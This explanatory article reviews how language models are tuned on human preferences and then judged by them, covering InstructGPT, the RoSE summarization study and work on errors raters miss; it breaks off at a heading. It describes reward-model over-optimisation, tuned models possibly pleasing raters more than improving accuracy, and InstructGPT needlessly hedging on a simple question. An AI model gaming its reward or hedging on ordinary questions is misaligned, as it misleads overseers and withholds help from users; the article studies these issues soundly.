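# Human feedback-tuned language models and the limits of preference-based evaluation

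## How models are trained on human preferences and then graded by them

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting program can answer questions, draft letters and write code, but nothing in that training rewards it for doing what a user asks. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a fairly clear case of this problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a prompt that asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, which would be a plausible continuation of the prompt on a web page.

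Preference tuning is any training that uses human judgements of output quality. Developers also use such judgements to check whether the training worked. They show people outputs from two models, ask which is better, and report how often each model wins. This is preference-based evaluation, which grades a model by overall ratings or by choices between outputs, without a prescribed test of correctness. There are good reasons for both practices, but combining them is awkward because a model trained to fit people's preferences will tend to do well when judged by those preferences, whether or not its answers are more accurate or more useful.

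### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2019 they were also using it on language models. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built on that work to train models that summarise Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Ouyang and colleagues then applied RLHF to almost anything a customer might type, and called the resulting models InstructGPT.

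To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test, and had them write good answers to prompts. The resulting set of demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Stiennon and colleagues had already pointed out that the training objective for imitation does not distinguish between making up a fact and picking a different synonym. Good demonstrations are also hard to write. People find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core intuition for why comparisons work so well.

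The team next collected comparisons by having a rater rank four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A single ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, one pass through the data was enough to overfit. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score meant to be higher for outputs the raters would prefer.

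The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model being tuned answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, and the reward model scored each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The prompts had no human labels. This makes the method affordable, but it also means a good deal can go wrong, because the training maximises the predicted approval of people who never see most of the answers.

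### The formulas behind it

The reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into one strength score per item. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%, and it would be the same if the scores were 102 and 101. Only the difference between scores matters, so a high score means that an answer should beat the alternatives, not that it is good in any absolute sense. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0.

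To fit the scores, the team minimised a loss over all the pairs. For a prompt $x$, with $y_w$ the output that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A. If the rater chose B, it is 1.31, and training changes the scores more. After many thousands of pairs, the predicted probabilities roughly match raters' choices. The match can't be much closer because raters disagree. Contractors on the InstructGPT project agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models matched the choices of the raters they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of raters whose choices weren't used in training 70% of the time. The reward models therefore predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would have.

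The reinforcement learning stage then looks for a model $\pi$ that maximises the average, over prompts and its own answers, of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term penalises the tuned model for drifting from the starting model. It grows as the tuned model becomes more likely than the starting model to write a given answer, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Stiennon and colleagues include it to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single style of answer and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. If outputs move too far from that range, the score keeps rising while quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

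When $\beta$ is small, optimisation turns a mild majority preference into something the model does almost every time. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B. At the exact maximum of the expression above, the odds of A over B become $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. With a reward gap of 1 and $\beta = 1$, the odds are 2.7 to 1, so the tuned model writes A 73% of the time it writes either, which matches the split among raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, even though more than a quarter of raters would prefer B. Real training runs stop short of the exact maximum, but they shift the model in the same direction.

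For the main InstructGPT models, the team added a third term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well.

Later methods dropped some of these steps. Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. The best model for a given reward has a known form, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. DPO uses this to train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, but its loss still comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, as *InstructionCP* (2024) notes in its survey of such methods.

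### The GPT-3.5 models

GPT-3.5 is a series of models that OpenAI tuned in different ways. OpenAI described the differences on a page called "Model index for researchers", which is no longer on its site. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces the page's two most important entries, and *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) shows how the models are related.

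| Model | Built on | Use of human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | Imitation of demonstrations and of outputs that raters scored 7 out of 7 |
| code-davinci-002 | GPT-3 lineage, with much added source code | No preference tuning listed |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Imitation of demonstrations and of outputs that raters scored 7 out of 7 |
| text-davinci-003 | An improvement on text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning (PPO) against reward models from human comparisons |

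ChatGPT followed at the end of 2022. OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the InstructGPT methods with added dialogue data, starting from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year. AIwire (2022) identified that model as text-davinci-003, but OpenAI did not do so in its announcement.

For most of 2022, outsiders assumed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes months of discussions with dozens of people in which the model's odd habits were treated as effects of RLHF and nobody objected. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* had contained a clue since January 2022, in a footnote saying that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method".

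It is not entirely clear how much FeedME, OpenAI's name for the recipe behind text-davinci-002, differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In FeedME, the model copies a fixed set of approved texts. In RLHF, it keeps producing new texts, and training reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly, including texts no rater has seen. This gives RLHF more room to exploit flaws in the reward model. But Jan Leike, one of the two leads of the InstructGPT team, told a commenter on the post that the samples rated 7 out of 7 came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from untuned ones. Leike didn't specify whether any of these were RLHF models, but if some were, text-davinci-002 picked up RLHF habits by copying their outputs. In either case, raters' judgments of overall quality determined which outputs the model was trained to resemble.

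### Ratings, votes and win rates

Before this period, researchers mostly graded generated text by comparing it with a reference, a text written by a person beforehand. ROUGE, the standard measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases the two texts share. It is cheap to run and gives the same result every time. But using it means treating the reference as the target, which stopped making sense once models got good. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred summaries from their smaller feedback-trained model to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. When people prefer the model's text to the reference, similarity to the reference is no longer much of a guide to quality. ROUGE scores matched raters' preferences on about 57% of pairs when both summaries came from models trained by imitation, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when both came from a feedback-trained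 model.

The same was true of news articles. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), Tanya Goyal, Junyi Jessy Li and Greg Durrett compared GPT-3 with older systems built to imitate the reference summaries. The older systems scored higher on every reference-based measure, but human readers preferred GPT-3. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning* (2023) relays the likely explanation that such measures reward imitating the references, which GPT-3 was not trained to do.

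A more basic difficulty was that most of what OpenAI's customers asked for had no answer key. Only about 18% of requests were for classification or question answering, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. There is no reference text for a request like "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", and even if there were, a good answer could share almost no words with it.

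Researchers can ask people to judge a model's outputs in several ways. An absolute rating puts one output on a scale, often 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Ratings are easy to average, but one rater's 5 may be another's 6. A pairwise vote avoids the need for a shared scale by asking only which of two outputs is better. Some interfaces also let raters say how much better it is, or declare a tie, as voters can on Arena, the public site that ranks models from users' blind votes. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as extra information, and that they often reduce even a graded vote to a win or loss before training the reward model. Relative judgements set no absolute standard, so a rater may be choosing the better of two wrong answers.

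Adding up the votes gives a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer a model's output. A win rate can only be interpreted relative to the opponent, as InstructGPT's 2022 results show. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the team added a few worked examples before GPT-3's prompt to help it follow instructions, the figure dropped to 71%. In Bradley–Terry terms, the gap between the models shrank from 1.7 to 0.9, so prompting alone closed nearly half of it. Raters also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-size GPT-3. This was striking at the time because it implied that a modest amount of human feedback could help users more than a hundredfold increase in size.

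### Post-training in 2026

Developers now call everything after next-token training "post-training", and reinforcement learning against a reward model is only one part of it. The big change is the use of rewards that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. The developers of the language model Mellum 2 used only such rewards in their reinforcement learning stage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every prompt in their data had an unambiguous check, so they never needed a reward model, whose noise might have swamped the training signal.

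That option exists only where answers can be checked. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, advises making a task checkable whenever possible, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't. Learned reward models are still used there. Developers also combine the two approaches. Lambert describes them building preference pairs automatically, with a correct solution as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser, and then training on them much as they would on human votes.

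The amount of human preference data used in the leading models is unclear. Lambert treats it as still central to RLHF and describes a data vendor contract of around half a million dollars as small. Many teams use judgements from another AI model instead, and the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is not public. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

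### The same judgement at both ends

The InstructGPT contractors who ranked outputs for training also carried out the main evaluation. The team also used scores from the reward model, which was trained on those rankings, to choose the final supervised model and the worked examples in GPT-3's prompt. Extra rounds of imitation training kept improving both the reward score and the human ratings, even though validation loss had shown overfitting after one round.

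Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had simply learned the quirks of the 40 people who produced its training data. New raters, who had produced none of that data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. This is decent evidence that the model had not just learned those quirks, though the new raters came from the same vendors. The test can't detect biases that both groups share. If most people give credit for a quality that has little to do with the task, or miss the same kind of error, new raters will too, and the win rate will stay about the same.

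Some of the improvement was clearly real. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures also came from raters, but the raters were answering a yes-or-no question about fabrication rather than saying which answer they liked.

In the same project, reinforcement learning made the model worse at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team recovered most of the loss with the extra training term on ordinary text. Raters' preferences hardly changed whether or not the term was included, so the win rate barely reflected the loss of ability or its partial recovery. The model also began hedging on simple questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.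 Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) warned that models adjusted with human feedback "may overfit unconstrained human evaluation", meaning evaluation that asks raters for an overall opinion and lets them decide what counts. The study compared several ways of asking people about the same summaries. The tuned model in the comparison, text-davinci-002, was trained to imitate highly rated outputs, so the evidence does not directly show that the same concern applies to models trained with RLHF.

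## The summarization experiment: highest preference score, lowest content match

The warning about overfitting rests on an experiment with news summaries. Researchers were asking people to grade summaries but seldom checking how far they could trust the answers, and Liu and colleagues were trying to fix this. They surveyed 55 summarization papers from three 2022 conferences, 39 of which used human raters. Only 12 reported how well the raters agreed, and none calculated whether the sample was big enough to detect a real difference between systems.

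Liu and colleagues wanted to measure salience, meaning that a summary contains all the important information in an article and nothing else. A rater can judge salience against the article (reference-free evaluation) or against a reference summary (reference-based evaluation). The second method is more constrained, but it assumes that the person who wrote the reference was right about what mattered. Liu and colleagues used it for their main dataset, while acknowledging that this assumption doesn't always hold.

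### Counting facts

The experiment's method splits each reference summary into Atomic Content Units (ACUs), single facts that a rater can mark as present in or absent from another summary. It refines the Pyramid method from 2004.

The researchers wrote the units themselves. For each sentence of the reference, they wrote one unit for the main clause and then one for each further fact, repeating only as much of the main clause as the fact needed to make sense. This took two to five minutes per summary and about 150 hours in total. Liu and colleagues concede that there may be no practical definition of an atomic fact, so two writers could split the same sentence differently. They argue that this shouldn't favour any system, since every system is scored against the same list.

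Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw the list of facts, the reference (for context) and one system's summary, and marked each fact as present in the summary or absent from it. Three workers did this for each summary in the test sets.

In one example, about a football match, Arsenal goalkeeper David Ospina collided with Chelsea's Oscar. The reference yields nine units, including "Oscar is Brazilian", "Oscar was taken off at half time" and "Didier Drogba replaced Oscar". Workers found seven of them in the summary by BRIO, a model trained specifically to summarise news, and three in the summary by GPT-3 (text-davinci-002). GPT-3's summary left out the half-time substitution but reported that television pundits thought Chelsea deserved a penalty and that some would have shown a red card. The pundits' views are not in the reference, so including them did not add to GPT-3's score.

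The basic score is the share of facts found. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of units for a reference and $\mathcal{A}_s$ the units that workers found in summary $s$, then

$$f(s,\mathcal{A}) = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

BRIO scores 0.78 on the football article and GPT-3 scores 0.33. The weakness of this formula is that a system could get a perfect score by copying out the whole article. Liu and colleagues therefore also define a normalised score, which shrinks when the summary is longer than the reference $r$:

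$$\tilde f_\alpha(s,\mathcal{A},r) = e^{\min\left(0,\; \frac{1-|s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)} f(s,\mathcal{A})$$

Here $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words. A summary no longer than its reference keeps its full score. For longer ones, a smaller $\alpha$ means a larger penalty. For the CNN/DailyMail news articles, the team set $\alpha$ to 2, the value that left the normalised score uncorrelated with length. In the football example, the reference has 29 words, BRIO's summary 44 and GPT-3's 58. GPT-3's summary is twice as long as the reference, so its score is multiplied by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61, and falls to 0.20. BRIO's score falls to 0.60.

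The resulting benchmark, RoSE (Robust Summarization Evaluation), holds about 22,000 summary-level annotations of 28 systems on three datasets, two of news articles and one of chat conversations. Some models count more than once among the 28 because their developers trained separate versions on different datasets. Agreement between workers was about 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In earlier collections of crowd judgements, it was 0.66 and 0.49.

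Part of that improvement comes from asking annotators an easier question. They can mostly settle whether a text mentions Didier Drogba by reading it. They don't have to decide what is important in the article, which is a matter of opinion, because the ACU method leaves that to whoever wrote the reference. Liu and colleagues themselves note that high agreement does not guarantee correctness.

### Four ways to judge the same summaries

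To find out how much the choice of method matters, the team had workers from the same pool rate the summaries of 100 of the CNN/DailyMail articles in three other ways, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Protocol | What the rater sees with the summary | What the rater decides | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Nothing | How good it seems, imagined as the summary of a longer news article | 0.35 |
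| Ref-free | The article | How well it captures all and only the key points | 0.22 |
| Ref-based | The reference summary | How similar the information in the two summaries is | 0.27 |
| ACU | The reference and its list of facts | Whether each fact is present | 0.75 |

Under the Prior protocol, raters judge summaries without seeing the article, so they can't know whether a summary leaves out the main point or gets it wrong. Their preferences are therefore input-agnostic, meaning that they don't depend on the article's content. Raters agreed with one another somewhat more under this protocol than when they could see the article.

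Raters scored twelve fine-tuned systems, which are models trained further on article–summary pairs, under all four protocols. The average scores under Prior and Ref-free had a correlation of 0.926, so how raters ranked the systems without the articles predicted quite well how they ranked them with the articles. Both sets of scores also correlated with summary length, at 0.833 for Prior and 0.875 for Ref-free.

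Ref-free ratings were almost unrelated to the content scores. Their correlation was −0.247 with Ref-based ratings and −0.093 with the normalised ACU score, although all three are supposed to measure salience. The two methods that use the reference correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.762.

These correlations cover only 12 systems, so a correlation must exceed about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically distinguishable from zero. The negative figures are therefore best read as no visible relationship, rather than as evidence that raters dislike good content. At the level of individual summaries, the correlation between Prior and Ref-free was lower, at 0.526, and the correlation between Ref-free and normalised ACU was 0.075. A shared preference for longer summaries explains part of the 0.926 correlation, which falls to about 0.74 when length is held constant.

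### GPT-3 against three other models

The team then ran a separate comparison on the same 100 articles between GPT-3, BRIO, BART (an older and simpler fine-tuned model) and T0 (a model trained on many language tasks at once). Raters also scored the reference summaries under the two protocols that don't measure other summaries against them.

| | GPT-3 | BRIO | BART | T0 | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
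| Prior | 3.72 | 3.51 | 3.58 | 3.33 | 2.85 |
| Ref-free | 3.76 | 3.49 | 3.52 | 3.24 | 2.94 |
| Ref-based | 2.74 | 3.07 | 2.93 | 2.84 | – |
| ACU | 0.268 | 0.429 | 0.367 | 0.295 | – |
| Average length in words | 69.5 | 66.4 | 69.5 | 61.6 | 54.9 |

GPT-3 comes first when raters say how good a summary is, with or without the article, and last when they compare its content with the reference. The ACU row shows the basic score, with no correction for length. Average lengths give a rough idea of what the correction would do:

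$$\text{GPT-3: } 0.268 \times e^{(1-69.5/54.9)/2} = 0.268 \times 0.876 \approx 0.23$$

$$\text{BRIO: } 0.429 \times e^{(1-66.4/54.9)/2} = 0.429 \times 0.901 \approx 0.39$$

The same calculation gives 0.32 for BART and 0.28 for T0, so the order doesn't change. This is a shortcut, since the formula should be applied to each summary separately and the results averaged. It slightly overestimates the scores because the formula gives no bonus for summaries shorter than their references to offset the penalties on longer ones. On the 500 articles for which Liu and colleagues calculated normalised scores in full, the shortcut gives BRIO 0.385 instead of the correct 0.372. This error is much too small to close the gap between BRIO and GPT-3.

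Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 benefits from a preference raters have before they see the article, and that this preference may influence ratings that are supposed to be based on the article. They examined four raters who had each annotated around 20 examples. The scores a rater gave after seeing the article (Ref-free) had an average correlation of 0.404 with the scores the same rater gave without it (Prior), but only 0.188 with other raters' Ref-free scores for the same summaries.

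This is suggestive, but it comes from only four people. Each person also scored the same summaries under both protocols, so some of the consistency could come from remembering the earlier score. A stable personal taste may also be a legitimate basis for judging a summary. For example, a reader who always wants the background explained will favour summaries that explain it, with or without the article.

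A more general problem with treating input-agnostic preferences as noise is that the text of a summary carries real information about its quality. A garbled summary is probably a bad one whatever the article was about. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from the input of reward models that grade mathematics solutions, and found that the scores barely changed. The parallel with summarization is loose, because these models had learned from correct and incorrect solutions, not from human preferences. But when one of them picked the best of 16 candidate solutions, average accuracy over four test sets was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% without any selection. Most of the benefit remained without the question, presumably because a worked solution reveals a lot about the problem it solves.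 A summary also reveals a lot about its article, though not what it leaves out.

The GPT-3 results suggest that raters may have taken the article into account. GPT-3 led BART by 0.14 points when raters didn't see the article and by 0.24 when they did, and its leads over BRIO and T0 grew as well. If raters had liked only GPT-3's style, showing them the article should have left the gap unchanged or narrowed it. The differences are small, so this is weak evidence against Liu and colleagues' conclusion.

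### Did the tuning cause the gap?

The claim of overfitting holds only if training on raters' preferences raised GPT-3's ratings more than it improved the summaries, or made the summaries worse while raising the ratings. The experiment can't establish this because it included one model tuned on human judgements and no version of that model from before the tuning. Overfitting is a hypothesis that fits the results, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

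The models in this comparison also differ in training data, not only in human feedback. BART, BRIO and T0 had all trained on CNN/DailyMail summaries, so they had learned what kind of fact tends to appear in them. GPT-3, as far as outsiders know, had not, so it would probably have scored low on ACUs even without human feedback. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* contains a small natural test of this. T0 beat GPT-3 on overlap with the references in three of the four datasets where the study compared them. The exception was Newsroom, the only one of the four not in T0's training data.

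The same split appears between BART and BRIO, neither of which had preference tuning, and this is another reason for doubt. Raters scored BART slightly higher than BRIO under Prior and Ref-free, but scored BRIO higher under Ref-based and ACU. Preference and content match can therefore diverge without tuning on human feedback, although such tuning might widen the gap.

The sample is also small by the team's own standards. They calculated that 100 articles give only about a 20% chance of detecting a difference between two systems one or two points apart on ROUGE, and that 500 articles give about a 50% chance. They considered 100 articles enough for comparing protocols, which was the purpose, but not for firm conclusions about which of two similar systems is better. GPT-3 trails BRIO on ACUs by a wide margin, but its last place is much less certain, because its score of 0.268 is close to T0's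 0.295.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to providing the missing control. People rated summaries by the original GPT-3, which had no preference tuning, and by the tuned version, called Instruct Davinci in the paper. On CNN/DailyMail articles, the tuned model averaged 4.15 out of 5 for coherence, against 2.65 for the original, and 4.60 for relevance, against 3.50. Even a tuned model with 350 million parameters scored higher on both measures than the untuned one with 175 billion.

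Most of this gap seems to come from whether the model followed the instruction at all. The untuned model often ignored the request and produced other text. After one summary, for example, it added the question "What is the main idea of the article?" With five example summaries in the prompt, the untuned model's scores rose to 3.95 for coherence and 4.34 for relevance, against 4.13 and 4.49 for the tuned model with the same examples. That leaves less than 0.2 points on each measure for all other effects of tuning, including any skill at pleasing raters.

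The control isn't exact, because text-davinci-002 isn't derived directly from the original GPT-3. The raters also had the article, and their ratings aren't accompanied by ACU scores. Scoring one model before and after tuning under all four protocols would settle the matter.

### Were the references any good?

The other explanation for GPT-3's results is that its summaries were better than the references, in which case a low match with the references is not a flaw. The raters in RoSE ranked the references below every model's summaries, which supports this explanation. The ACU method still gives the references the highest possible score, because it measures how well a text matches their content.

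How these datasets were made makes this quite plausible. The CNN/DailyMail references are the bullet points that ran alongside the articles on the websites, and they weren't written for researchers. In XSum, the BBC dataset, the reference is the article's opening sentence, which the dataset's makers removed from the article and used as its summary. One CNN/DailyMail reference, for an article about a £140,000 Hermès handbag, begins by calling a "rare tote" exclusive and doesn't mention Hermès until its last word. Raters in the study by Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues gave the CNN/DailyMail references 3.20 for coherence, compared with 3.94 for BRIO. They judged only 37% of the XSum references to be faithful to the article, which is not surprising, since the references contain facts that are no longer in the article.

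In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett blame the references rather than the model. They showed people summaries of 100 recent CNN articles and asked which they would want to see while browsing the web. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best or joint best for 58% of articles, BRIO's for 36% and T0's for 8%. The raters got no definition of a good summary, so this is the kind of unconstrained evaluation that Liu and colleagues distrust. But the raters also had to explain their choices, and they complained that T0 missed key points and included irrelevant details such as long quotes. In a parallel test on BBC articles, they complained that BRIO's summaries were misleading or wrong. People can invent reasons after the fact, but these complaints are at least about how well the summaries conveyed the articles.

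In the same study, GPT-3's CNN summaries covered more of the article in less detail, with 10.5 named entities per 100 words against 12.9 for BRIO. This may help explain GPT-3's poor content match, since a summary needs specific details to match units such as "Oscar is Brazilian". Whether specific details or broader coverage is more useful to a reader depends on what the summary is for.

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models*, tested the explanation most directly by changing the reference summaries but keeping the same models. Three news experts wrote new summaries for 200 articles from each of the two news datasets, spending 25 to 30 minutes on each CNN/DailyMail summary. The researchers then scored the models against the old and new references with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on shared word sequences.

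| Model and articles | Original references | Expert references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, CNN/DailyMail | 27.5 | 34.3 |
| BART (large), CNN/DailyMail | 37.2 | 34.3 |
| GPT-3, XSum | 15.9 | 25.4 |
| BART (large), XSum | 26.8 | 17.9 |

A gap of almost ten points on CNN/DailyMail disappeared, and on XSum the order reversed. This is strong evidence that much of GPT-3's low score in such tests comes from the references. The result doesn't carry over exactly to RoSE, because ROUGE counts shared wording and ACUs count shared facts. Like GPT-3, the experts also wrote longer sentences than the original bullet points, so some of the improvement may come from a similar style. When humans compared the summaries in the same study, GPT-3's were still not as good as the experts'.

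Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues also replaced the references with summaries that freelance writers on Upwork wrote for $4 each. To control for length, they prompted Instruct Davinci so that its summaries averaged 52 words, compared with 53 for the writers'. Overall, raters preferred each set equally often. They rated the writers' summaries as more informative 51% of the time, also a tie, even though the writers paraphrased freely and the model copied long stretches of the article.

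This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute. GPT-3 was about as good as a paid writer, which is some evidence against the idea that its popularity was an artefact of tuning. But agreement between raters on which summary was better was only 0.07, barely above chance. Individual raters consistently preferred either the model or the writers, and these preferences cancelled out. One of the study's writers, who paraphrased heavily in their own summaries, preferred the model's copied ones 57% of the time. When raters were asked which summary contained more facts, agreement rose to 0.32. That supports Liu and colleagues' advice to ask raters about a stated quality rather than for an overall opinion, whether or not their suspicion about tuning is right. The freelance study argues against the other half of their method, however, on the grounds that treating any reference as the truth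 is too restrictive once models write about as well as people.

Yixin Liu, first author on the RoSE paper, soon moved closer to this view. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2023) describe raters' preference for model summaries as a "quality issue of existing reference summaries" and suggest that poor references had limited the models trained on them. They retrained BART using summaries and rankings from OpenAI's models. Expert raters judged the best retrained version to be at least as good as GPT-3.5 in 50% of cases, compared with 4% for BART trained on the original references.

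Other work from the same period found non-stylistic faults in human references. The 2023 paper *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* counted sentences with made-up content. For multi-document news, it found 62 in human summaries and 5 in GPT-4's. When summaries were written in a different language from the source, the counts were about equal.

Later models have also done better against the old references. In *QAPyramid*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) rescored 50 of the RoSE articles with a finer version of the fact-counting method, which gives partial credit when a summary gets only part of a fact right. GPT-4's summaries contained 55% of the references' content and BRIO's contained 56%. After a penalty for length and repetition, GPT-4 scored 0.46 and BRIO 0.53. GPT-4's prompt also included one example summary, while GPT-3's prompt in RoSE had none. Even so, a model tuned on human preferences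 can evidently match the references about as well as one trained to imitate them, so such tuning doesn't inevitably lead to low content match.

Newer studies disagree about whether people still prefer the models' summaries. In *References Matter* (2025), three graduate students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents, each with five human-written references, and typically scored the models higher. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material ranging from Chinese fiction to European Union law. Raters ranked the human reference above any given model in 66% to 90% of cases. The references scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence. The human advantage on content grew on every dataset when the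 researchers added new human summaries that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* attributes language models' earlier wins to overall judgements that mix up fluency and content. That can't be the whole explanation, because its own overall rankings favoured the human writers. The choice of references probably matters at least as much. The paper's references came from professional annotators, crowd workers and subject experts, under varying conditions, whereas GPT-3 was compared with website bullet points in 2022.

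## Errors that raters overlook

Raters can tell within seconds whether an answer is fluent, polite and on topic, but checking whether it is true may mean searching the web, running code or reading a long document. They can give an overall score without doing this work, and they can't deduct points for errors they haven't noticed. Suppose raters deduct two points for each factual error they notice, but notice only one in five. The average deduction per error is then 0.4 points, less than the half point they might deduct for a formatting flaw that everyone sees. The score would undervalue accuracy even if raters cared about it more than anything else.

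The summarization studies were mainly about what a summary included or left out. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) looked at mistakes in a wider range of texts and tried to measure how much each kind counts towards an overall score.

### What an overall score picks up

The study used ten types of error that would be faults in almost any text: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring the requested format or length, exceeding a chatbot's limits (for example, by offering to make a phone call), irrelevance, factual error, self-contradiction and inconsistency. Inconsistency means misstating something in the request, such as a fact from the article the model had to summarise.

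Four language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and human-written reference texts served as a fifth source. One group of crowd workers marked whether each output contained each of the ten errors. A different group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Separating the groups mattered because the error checkers also gave overall scores at the end, and for almost every error type those scores tracked the errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list.

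With 900 outputs marked and rated, the team fitted a regression that predicts the overall score $s$ from the errors:

$$\hat{s} = b - \sum_{k=1}^{10} w_k e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if the output contains error type $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, so $w_k$ is the number of points the error takes off the score. Six of the ten types had some weight. Refusal had the most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less.

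We can conclude little from the four error types that got no weight. The team used Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, and rare errors are especially likely to be dropped this way. With the penalty they chose, and in the method's usual form, an error found in 1% of outputs would have to lower the rating by roughly a whole point to get any weight. The four types were also the rarest, so raters might well mind harmful content if they saw more of it. Refusals were rare too, at about 2% of outputs, so the method can't explain why they ranked first.

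Raters have some reason to penalize refusals more than factual errors. A refusal leaves the user with nothing, while a how-to guide with one wrong detail may still be useful. Refusals are also easier to notice. Agreement between error checkers was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that people still reward direct answers to sensitive requests somewhat more than AI judges do. The difference was about four percentage points of win rate when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

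The low weight on factual errors is harder to interpret because the error marks also came from crowd workers. If many of the marks were wrong, the regression would understate how much a real error lowers a text's rating once a rater notices it. One reason to doubt the marks is that the error checkers found factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts, a higher rate than for any of the four models, which is possible but surprising. So the regression can't separate raters who missed an error from raters who saw it and didn't mind.

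Hosking and colleagues also planted mismatched outputs, the same model's answers to a different prompt. Raters scored these below the other output in the pair more than 97% of the time, so they were reading the prompts. The error checkers correctly marked the mismatched outputs as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though pairing a text with the wrong prompt doesn't add either. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't rise. The checkers seem to have formed a low opinion of the outputs and relied on it instead of doing the checks that take the most effort.

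The pay rates suggest that little time went into checking. Workers earned £0.30 for rating a pair of outputs and £0.60 for marking a pair for errors, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour. That implies less than a minute and a half for a typical rating, and less than three minutes to check two outputs for up to ten kinds of error. The error checkers were also instructed to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia.

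### The effect of a confident tone

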